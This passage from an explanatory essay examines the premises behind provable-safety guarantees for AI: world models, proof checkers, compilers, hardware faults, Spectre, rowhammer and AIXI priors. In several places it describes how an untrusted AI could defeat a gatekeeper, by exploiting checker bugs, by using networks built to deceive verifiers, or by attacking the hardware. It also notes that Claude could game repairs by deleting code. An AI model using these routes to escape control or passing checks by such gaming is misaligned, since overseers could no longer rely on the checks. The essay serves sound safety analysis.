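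Dickson also argues that provers lack the data they need. In his view, predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require a physical simulation of an entire human body and measurements of its starting state. Ammann agrees that this would be necessary to predict how many times someone will cough. To guarantee that the virus can't infect anyone, she proposes a much smaller calculation. For each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, it would model a tiny patch of cell membrane to see whether the pair could let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

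Ammann's example shows that a guarantee can need far less data than a prediction, but the guarantee in it still depends on two biological premises. The list of surface proteins must be complete for everyone, and any error in the model of each pair must overstate the danger, not understate it. Some viruses, such as herpes simplex, use several proteins together to enter a cell, so testing one pair at a time might miss a danger.

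Omohundro gives a different answer in the comments. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA sequences are safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much easier to prove, since it only involves comparing a requested sequence with a list. But it is narrower than the proposal in their 2023 paper, in which biochemical design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Under the newer plan, the board would judge safety without a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose an AI that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a bound, so Dickson's objection applies to their proposal.

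Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a proof that the probability of failure is below some bound, or even an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computer runs for longer. Dickson is therefore wrong about them when he describes the advocates as mostly promising failure rates of 0%. His description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies or escapes must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. A bound may not be enough for the worst dangers. Few people would call a synthesiser safe if it had up to a 1% chance of producing a deadly virus.

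Dickson also objects that guarantees might cover only short periods. Ammann responds with a design that needs only short guarantees. An advanced controller runs the machine, with a simpler, trusted one as backup. The verifier only has to show that two steps from now the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety. If it can't, the simple controller takes over at once. For the delivery robot, an advanced route planner could drive as long as the old stopping program could still halt the robot in time. This makes the proof easier, but the calculation still uses a stopping distance, which could be wrong if the brakes are worn.

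Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a model good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may not be good enough for a proof, which has to cover every plan. People might also be unable to read the AI's model. The second reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a formal model at least lets others see and criticise those beliefs. Smith's critique of correctness proofs is compatible with this second reply.

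Dickson's critique is still right that no proof can remove the uncertainty about the model, and that for some dangers nobody has a good enough model to start with. Ammann accepts the second point for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for systems dominated by chaotic dynamics. She recommends the approach for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The reply that secure infrastructure would make general AI less dangerous partly answers this objection, but a guarantee that a power grid is secure doesn't cover the behavior of the AI that might attack it.

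### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", designed it in early 2024. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that checks its outputs first.

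The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million for a single team to lead the machine-learning strand (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025), but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. He also expected that the programme would probably not have selected any team.

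Ammann, now the programme's director, sets out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The £18 million has gone to the tools, which are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs while people review the important parts. She says the direction also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, therefore concentrates on making society more resilient.

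Its first area of application is cybersecurity. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between the parts of systems such as a power grid or air traffic control. There is good evidence that this kind of verification helps. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing the proofs took so much labour that few others could do the same, and AI may remove that obstacle.

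The environment of a firewall is also unusually easy to describe because it consists mostly of messages in known formats. The programme has thus started with environments that are more like FairBot's opponent, which is a program, than like a physical corridor. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For models of scientific subjects such as epidemics and the climate, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Smith said something similar in 1985 about all such proofs.

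The programme's new plan supports one of Dickson's reasons for doubting that AI would help in time. He accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but thought modelling and specification were the harder work. ARIA now expects general AI models to supply many of the abilities the programme needs, but Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully.

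### From the agent's beliefs to the prover's assumptions

An AI's decision rule leads to good results only if its world model is accurate. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the function ψ(π, m) depends only on what the AI does in each situation (π) and what the prover's model predicts will follow (m), not on the AI's beliefs. An AI with absurd beliefs, or one that wants to do harm, can pass if its actions are acceptable in the model. The proof therefore assumes that the prover's model includes everything the real environment might do, rather than that the AI's own world model is accurate.

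A prover with a correct model of the environment will catch an agent whose model is wrong, as in the lift controller example. But if the prover's model also leaves out the glass door, the delivery robot will receive its certificate and still drive into the door.

One reason to prefer the new premise is that people can write the prover's model in a form they can read, while an advanced AI's beliefs may be hidden in a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so an environment may be easier to describe than a competent agent. They leave open how often this is true outside games. The prover's model can also be vaguer than the agent's, because it only has to rule out unacceptable actions, not identify the best one.

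But the new premise, that the model is accurate, can fail too. Suppose that errors in a gatekeeper's model make one in 1,000 harmful proposals look safe. If an AI submits 5,000 harmful proposals, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is about 99.3%. An AI that can study the model can also look for the errors directly instead of relying on chance.

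## The assumption that the proof is sound and the machine runs the program

A gatekeeper with a perfect model of the world could still let a harmful proposal through if the proof about it contained a mistake, or if its computer ran something other than the program in the proof. The delivery robot's two-line theorem has the same limits. It is about text that a programmer wrote, which a *compiler* translates into machine code, a list of very simple instructions. The operating system loads the machine code and passes data between it and the camera and motors. The processor carries out the instructions, and memory chips hold the variable "obstacle" as an electric charge. An error at any of these steps could send the robot into a filing cabinet even though the theorem about the text was true.

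The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply but that the proof does not establish. Engineers have recently become much better at shrinking its software part.

### How OSS-Verify works

OSS-Verify is a joint project of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks. By comparison, experts spent about twenty person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls memory and devices) that had taken two person-years to build.

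The project makes use of tests that developers already maintain. A *fuzz test* feeds random bytes to a library and watches for crashes, and a short program called a *harness* passes the bytes on. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the harness, the library and all the other code they need into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple, public instruction set. The compiler also inserts checks that make the program crash if it uses memory it shouldn't.
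2. Software joins this program to formal descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, and generates the statement to prove: for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.
3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new statement about the repaired program, and Claude has to prove that one.

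Claude could cheat in the last step by removing any code that might crash, much as deleting the delivery robot's camera code made its theorem easy to prove. The researchers therefore penalise repairs, give extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and audit a log of every repair.

The proofs cover 239 harnesses, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives the size of the program behind such a proof as 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction, and the total as 180 million lines.

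Nobody could read that much, but Lim and colleagues explain that nobody has to if three conditions hold. The harness and the theorem must express what people mean by "correct", which is doubtful when a harness uses a library in only one way. The formal descriptions of RISC-V and Linux must match real processors and the real Linux. Finally, Rocq's checker must be sound, and so must the compiler, operating system and hardware it depends on.

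### Errors in the proof and its checker

Human reviewers are a poor substitute for such a checker. The faulty four-page proof that MIRI cites came from a 2007 paper on digital signatures by Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues. The paper passed review at a leading security conference, but in 2009 Hwang, Lee and Yung showed how to forge the signatures.

Proof checkers have errors too. Sozeau and colleagues (2020) report in *Coq Coq Correct!* that, on average, one critical bug had been found in Coq each year. Such a bug can let someone prove a false statement. The researchers wrote a new checker for most of Coq's language and proved in Coq that it is correct. But they had to assume a key property of Coq's logic, because a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

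A proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on a bug in the checker, because triggering one usually takes an odd combination of features. This holds even at one bug a year in a project that relies on 180 million lines of proof. The risk is greater when a program searches for anything that the checker will accept. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people discussing new proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a bug in the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could rely on a proof from an AI they don't trust, but this requires a checker without any bug that the AI can find.

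The best remedy is to check the same proof on different computers, using several small checkers written by different people. A false proof would then be accepted only if every checker had a bug that let it through, and a temporary hardware error during one check does no harm. This is practical because the checking only has to succeed once, whereas the robot's processor has to work every time the robot moves. Several checkers don't help if they all implement the same mistaken rule, or if the theorem doesn't state what people think it does.

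### From source code to machine code

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler is also correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Some made the compiler crash, which a programmer would notice. Others made it produce wrong machine code without warning, so a robot might have an instruction to drive where its source code has an instruction to stop.

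CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its machine code behaves as the source code requires. Yang and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time and found no case where the verified parts silently produced wrong code. They did find problems outside those parts, including a formal description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. A verified compiler removes the need to trust the translation, but people still have to trust the descriptions of the source language and the processor.

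A proof about the machine code itself does not rely on the compiler. The 2009 proof about seL4 connected the kernel's C code to its specification. According to the seL4 website, later work extended the proof to the machine code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler or the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces together. OSS-Verify works on machine code from the start. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives another advantage of this approach, that one description of a processor serves for programs in every language.

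| What could be wrong | Proof about source code | Proof about machine code |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the programming language | Trusted | Not needed |
| Compiler and linker | Trusted | Not needed |
| Description of the processor | Trusted, as part of the compiler | Trusted |
| Description of the operating system | Trusted | Trusted |
| The physical processor and memory | Trusted | Trusted |

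The compiler can return to the trusted base when people compile a verified library for a different processor. OSS-Verify's theorems are about RISC-V programs, but most laptops have x86 processors. Someone who compiles the same library for a laptop runs different machine code, and has to trust that the compiler preserved the properties Claude proved. Leip reports a proof about a complete x86 program under Linux. The x86 instruction set is harder to describe formally than RISC-V, but far more computers use it.

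The checks that the compiler inserts raise a similar problem. A proof that the program never crashes is about its machine code, so it doesn't depend on trusting the compiler. But it shows that the library never misuses memory only if every misuse would cause a crash. If the compiler left out a check, or if a stray access skipped over the guarded area and landed in another valid piece of memory, the theorem would still be true but wouldn't rule out memory misuse.

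### Arithmetic that isn't exact

A proof can also fail to fit a program because the two use different arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so the order of a calculation affects the answer:

> (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0
>
> (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1

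In exact arithmetic, both are 1. A neural network adds thousands of products to compute each output, and the order of addition depends on the chip and the software.

Programs that verify neural networks typically calculate a range that is certain to contain the exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the deployed network's output can lie outside this range. For example, a verifier could correctly report that the exact answer is 1, while the deployed program returns 0. To show that this matters, they built networks that detect the order and precision of the host machine's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested.

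They designed these networks to deceive. In an ordinary network, rounding is more likely to matter only for inputs near the border between two answers. But a verifier used to check networks from an untrusted source has to handle deceptive ones. A sound method would have to cover the rounding in every order of calculation that the deployed system might use, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation. A proof about machine code that runs one instruction at a time avoids the problem, because the code fixes the order and precision.

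### The operating system and other unverified code

Verified programs depend on unverified ones to read files and send messages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that their developers had proved correct, each running across several networked computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

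| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The last row is good evidence that the proofs worked, since protocol errors are common in unverified systems of this kind. The first row shows how little the proofs help a user whose server crashes because of code next to the verified part. A recent example is lean-zip, a program for ZIP files with verified compression and decompression. The code that reads the file's table of contents is unverified, and a 156-byte file that declares an enormous size makes the program run out of memory and crash.

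OSS-Verify leaves less room for such bugs, because each program it verifies includes the connecting code. The only parts left outside the proofs are the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux. The proofs cover every response that the Linux description includes, but the real Linux might give one that it omits. The description also covers only programs that do one thing at a time within a fixed amount of memory. Keles considers the trusted base "still huge" for this reason, and wants separate checks of both descriptions. Researchers can test the RISC-V description by running the same instructions in it and on a real chip and comparing the results, but such tests can't cover every case.

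Researchers can also verify the operating system together with the programs. A 2026 proof about xv6, a small teaching kernel, starts with the computer switched off and covers eight processor cores, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. It doesn't need a description of Linux, but it still needs one of the processor.

### Why Spectre was outside the proofs

A description of a processor can be right about the result of every instruction and still leave out something that an attacker can use. In January 2018, researchers made public an attack called Spectre that affected most modern processors. It exploits the guesses that a processor makes to save time. When the next step depends on a condition it hasn't evaluated yet, the processor guesses the answer, works ahead, and discards the results if the guess was wrong.

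Suppose that a kernel looks up entries in a table of 100 items for other programs, and first checks that the requested position is below 100. An attacker can proceed as follows:

1. The attacker requests many valid positions, so the processor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position far beyond the table, where the kernel keeps a secret byte.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed. It reads the secret byte and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next.
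4. The check fails, and the processor discards everything it has read. However, a copy of the last place it read remains in the *cache*, a small, fast memory.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fastest one gives away the secret.

The third step requires kernel code that uses the table entry as a position in a second lookup, which is common.

A proof that this kernel never reads beyond its table would be valid, because in the formal description the processor evaluates the check first and, if the check fails, never reaches the instruction that reads the table. Such descriptions specify what memory contains after each instruction, but they don't include a cache or a clock, so they can't represent the attacker's measurement. According to the seL4 website, the seL4 proof of confidentiality covers possible leaks through what the kernel stores but excludes leaks through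 timing, which people have to deal with by experiment.

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, from the research group behind the kernel, describes work to close this gap. The group has evaluated methods for preventing timing leaks in seL4 and is formally defining what it would mean for these methods to work. It is also investigating how its proofs could account for the part of the processor that translates memory addresses, a problem it describes as still unsolved. A proof about timing would require facts about when and how a chip clears its caches, which manufacturers don't always publish.

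Spectre only reads data, so it wouldn't change any command the delivery robot gives. A theorem about which actions an agent selects would still hold. But an AI could use Spectre to read a password stored on the same computer, despite a correct proof that it can't obtain the password.

### Processors and memory that make mistakes

Even a complete description of a processor covers only its design, and individual chips can be defective. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports that Google finds a few processor cores per several thousand machines that sometimes miscalculate without warning. One core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed its own error when decrypting, so the data came back intact on that core and as gibberish on any other. Repeating or reversing the calculation on that core would not have revealed the error.

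Large AI training runs give some idea of how often this happens, because they keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, or one case per roughly 3.5 million processor-hours, which is about 400 years on a single processor. The true rate is higher, because the six cases include only corruption that was noticed. The average also understates the rate on a defective chip.

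*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma et al., 2025) compared training on machines known to silently corrupt data with training on healthy ones. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but training on a faulty machine could still end with different weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour). A proof of what the training program computes would not apply to a model altered in this way.

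Error-correcting memory protects stored data by keeping a few extra bits with each word of memory, typically enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. It does not catch a processor's calculation errors, because it stores a wrong result the same way it stores a right one.

Engineers can guard against wrong calculations by having three computers do the same work and taking the majority answer. Suppose each computer is independently wrong once in 10,000 runs. The vote fails only if at least two are wrong, which happens at most about three times in 100 million runs. But if 1% of the errors come from a flaw that all three share, the vote fails about once in a million runs, over thirty times as often. Intel's original Pentium processor had such a flaw. Its designers had left entries out of a table used for division, so three affected Pentiums would have returned the same wrong quotient.

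Another remedy is to account for hardware faults in the theorem. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) have built a framework called LAPSE for proving that machine code works correctly despite such faults. Its model of the processor allows faults to occur, so a proof has to cover the executions in which they do. The delivery robot's programmer could, for instance, store "obstacle" in two places and let the robot drive only if both copies are false. A fault in one copy then can't make the robot drive at an obstacle that it has detected. The proof covers only the faults that the model allows. If the model allows one fault at a time, the proof doesn't cover faults in both copies, and if it allows faults only in the variable, the proof doesn't cover a fault in the motor command.

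### Faults that somebody causes

For random faults, the premise that the machine works is probably the most secure of the four behind a claim about results. Engineers can measure how often chips fail, apply what they learn to millions of chips of the same design, and add spare processors if the rate is too high. They can't do this for surprises in a corridor, such as a sheet of glass leaning against the wall. Surprises of that kind came up once in 10,000 trips in the earlier example, and spare processors would not make them less frequent.

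These rates are a poor guide to faults that somebody causes on purpose. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used a rowhammer attack, which alters memory cells by rapidly accessing their neighbours, to flip eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. By changing one well-chosen bit in an image-recognition network, they cut its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The bit was in one weight's exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. In the 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a small number by 65,536.

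Nvidia recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which corrects single flips. On this card, it can slow AI programs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. It isn't a complete defence. In *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, Cojocaru and colleagues (2019) attacked the error-correcting memory of ordinary servers and produced three flips in the same word, which the correction can miss. Three independent random flips in one word would be extremely rare, but an attacker can keep trying until they occur together. Voting among three computers has a similar weakness if the same attack works on all of them.

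An AI that can write and run its own code could carry out a rowhammer attack on the computer meant to contain it, even if none of its instructions writes to the gatekeeper's memory. Whether an AI would try depends on its criterion and its beliefs. If these never rank such an attack highest, a proof that the AI follows its criterion also protects the hardware from the AI, at least until a fault breaks the program that the proof is about. The gatekeeper designs that Dalrymple and Ciliberto and their colleagues propose are meant to work even with an AI that wants to do harm, so they can't rely on this protection, and the assumption that the hardware runs the program correctly may be one of their weaker premises.

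## The assumption that the agent's world model is accurate

An agent on flawless hardware can still do harm by acting correctly on a false belief. The delivery robot does this when it drives into the glass door, and the same kind of error contributed to an airliner crash in 1993.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind. Once on the runway, they could brake in three ways, each with its own conditions. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation (1994), in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, lists them:

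| Device | Condition for using it |
|---|---|
| Spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift | Both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers on the engines | Both main legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs have reached 80% of a reference speed |

The first two conditions make sense because using spoilers or reversers at the wrong moment in the air could make an aircraft crash. A landing gear leg compresses only under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.

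The pilots banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right leg touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left leg did not compress until nine seconds and 755 metres later. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that early in this period the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. The wheels didn't spin up either, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water. The spoilers and reversers therefore stayed locked, although the pilots had already set the reverser levers to full. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left leg compressed. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

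The software made the right decision for an aircraft in flight. This could happen without a faulty sensor, because the left leg was uncompressed and the wheels were turning slowly. The false premise was that an aircraft on the runway always compresses both legs or spins up its wheels. In Jackson's scheme, that premise belongs to the environment assertion E. The flight recorder shows a radio altitude of zero for most of the nine seconds, but the conditions for braking did not include altitude.

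The commission attributed the accident to incorrect decisions and actions by the crew. They had landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, when they could still have broken off the landing. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and that they could not override the locks.

Leyman's calculations support both parts of this finding. With no delay in braking and everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. If the pilots had kept within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, the aircraft would have landed level, both legs would have compressed promptly, and it would have stopped after 2,225 metres. The rule about the landing gear was therefore accurate enough for landings within the limits, but a proof that relied on it would also have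 had to assume that pilots stay within them.

Leyman notes that the Airbus A330 and A340 require only one main leg and the nose leg to be on the ground. At Warsaw, the nose leg touched down three seconds after the right leg, so this rule would have saved about six seconds. But a looser condition may also be easier to meet by mistake in the air.

### Beliefs that experience never corrects

The A320's designers had fixed the rule in advance. An agent that learns might discover such a mistake by itself, and AIXI, Hutter's model of a reward-maximising agent, seems well suited to do so. AIXI starts with a *prior*, which gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program can describe. It updates these probabilities as it observes the results of its actions, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited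 computing power, but it satisfies a perfect decision guarantee by definition.

The usual prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for a system that only predicts, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent's actions determine what it observes, so a bad prior can stop the agent from ever making the observation that would correct that prior.

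Their proof uses what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Let π be any policy that a computer could follow. Let ξ be an ordinary AIXI mixture of all the environments, and ε a small positive number.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever.
2. Build a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every environment a positive probability, because ξ does.
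3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation can favour one over the other. The agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), and its probability for ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε).
4. Deviating from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

As long as following π is worth more than ε under ξ, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many possible actions and observations, and a discount that gives future rewards a finite total weight.

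Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π gets every third bit right. With ε = 0.01, the agent expects about 0.33 from following π and less than 0.01 from trying anything else. It will keep predicting a third of the bits correctly, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin. AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, so the agent's forecasts of its own rewards are accurate, and comparing its predictions with its experience would not reveal any error.

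Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is an unnatural choice, but point out that attempts to define a natural one have failed. The prior also need not make ordinary environments very improbable. They calculate that with ε = 0.01, the programming language behind the dogmatic prior makes every ordinary program only seven bits longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself.

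A less contrived prior can stop exploration too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5. A second action either yields 0 forever or switches from 0 to 1 at some unknown step and stays there. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the second action will always yield 0. At the start, trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always yield 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, even if it would have yielded 1 from step 101 onwards.

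The theorem about dogmatic priors has exceptions. In the most important one, the agent observes the full state of its environment, can get from any state to any other, and looks further and further ahead as time passes. Such an agent learns to act optimally if it maximises expected reward. Researchers call an environment *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other. An office with a staircase is not ergodic for a robot that can't survive a fall, because the robot can't return to its earlier states after falling.

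### Why "optimal in every environment" can mean nothing

Another way to avoid relying on the agent's beliefs is to prove something about its performance in all environments at once. Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the comparison includes all the environments that AIXI considers.

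Suppose that some policy σ did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history of actions and observations. Now consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action, and 0 forever otherwise. A short program can describe this environment, since it only has to store one finite history and one action. So the environment belongs to the class, and π does better in it than σ, which contradicts the supposition.

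A robot that drives into every wall is Pareto optimal, because some computable world rewards robots for hitting walls. The theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is true, but it rules out no behaviour. To say that one policy is better than another, we have to either assume that some environments are more likely than others or exclude some environments.

### The cost of testing every belief

If the problem is too little exploration, we could require the agent to explore enough to correct its mistakes. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current situation. The strong version requires the shortfall to tend to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time.

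Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will almost certainly either destroy itself or lose the ability to. Their theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it, and a fixed plan would succeed each time with a probability above some fixed positive number. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, an event counts as accessible only if these opportunities also make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

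The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose that the delivery robot approaches the stairs nine times and then never again. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the tenth approach and then gives maximal reward forever. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, and its guarantee covers both. It would therefore stop at nine in the other environment too and fall short forever, so the guarantee would be false. The same argument applies after any number of approaches. If each approach has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving is at most 37% for 1,000 approaches and at most 0.005% for 10,000.

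The alternative to destruction is that the agent loses the opportunity to destroy itself, for example because somebody locks the robot in a cupboard. Cohen and colleagues call this "incapacitated", since an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself. The word is too strong for some cases, since a chess program works well without being able to destroy itself, and a gate across the stairs can protect a robot without disabling it. The theorem also gives no time by which the agent would be destroyed. But it shows that designers who want a guarantee of learning in every environment must either accept the danger or remove it beforehand, and removing it requires knowing what is dangerous.

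Cohen and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable for an agent to leave some beliefs untested. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

### Why maximising finds the errors

The agents in these theorems go wrong when they are too pessimistic about actions they never try. Optimistic errors are a more immediate danger for an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate, because it tends to pick actions it has overestimated, an effect Smith and Winkler described as the optimizer's curse.

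Suppose that 100 options are equally good, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. About one such error in 100 exceeds 2.33, so the largest of them will usually be somewhere near or above that. Its exact average is

> 100 ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)⁹⁹ dz ≈ 2.51

Here φ(z) is the probability density of an error of size z, and Φ(z)⁹⁹ is the probability that the other 99 errors are all smaller. The factor of 100 accounts for the fact that any of the 100 options could have the largest error. The agent therefore overestimates the apparent best option by about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

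| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the apparent best |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

This optimistic bias doesn't depend on errors being normally distributed. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages. If an agent takes the highest of several unbiased estimates, the average of that highest estimate can't be lower than the true value of the best option, and is usually higher.

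When the options' true values differ, the overestimate is smaller, but the agent also loses value by choosing the wrong option. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for true values that are themselves normally distributed. If they vary as much as the errors do, the option that looks best out of 100 is overestimated by 1.77 standard deviations on average, and its true value is on average 0.73 standard deviations below that of the best option. Smith and Winkler's correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaces some wrong figures in their original simulations but confirms that the overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart.

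The danger is greater if the agent knows some options less well than others. Arbuzov calculates what happens when ten bidders estimate the value of the same item, with errors whose standard deviations range from 0.2 to 1.1, and the highest estimate wins. The most precise bidder wins less than 1% of the time and the least precise about 20%. The same calculation applies to an agent with ten equally good options, so it will rarely pick the option it understands best and will often pick the one it understands worst. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, so an error that raises an estimate helps an option win just as much as real merit does, which is why the robot that wrongly rated the loading bay at 90 drove among the lorries.

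Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, and moving unreliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the agent makes the same choice but gives a more modest forecast. If they aren't, the correction can change the choice. But the agent has to know which of its estimates are unreliable, and the robot did not know that its model of the loading bay was poor. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method for estimating a chosen option's value isn't necessarily the best one for choosing with little regret.

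Averaging several world models helps to the extent that their errors are independent. In another of Arbuzov's calculations, judges score 20 equally good AI models. Each judge consistently favors particular models and also makes random errors. A single judge overestimates the winner by 2.09 units. With ten judges, the overestimate falls to 0.66 if their preferences are independent, but only to 1.07 if their preferences have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, adding more judges can't bring it below 0.89. World models trained on the same data could have the same problem.

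### Comparing the model with reality during operation

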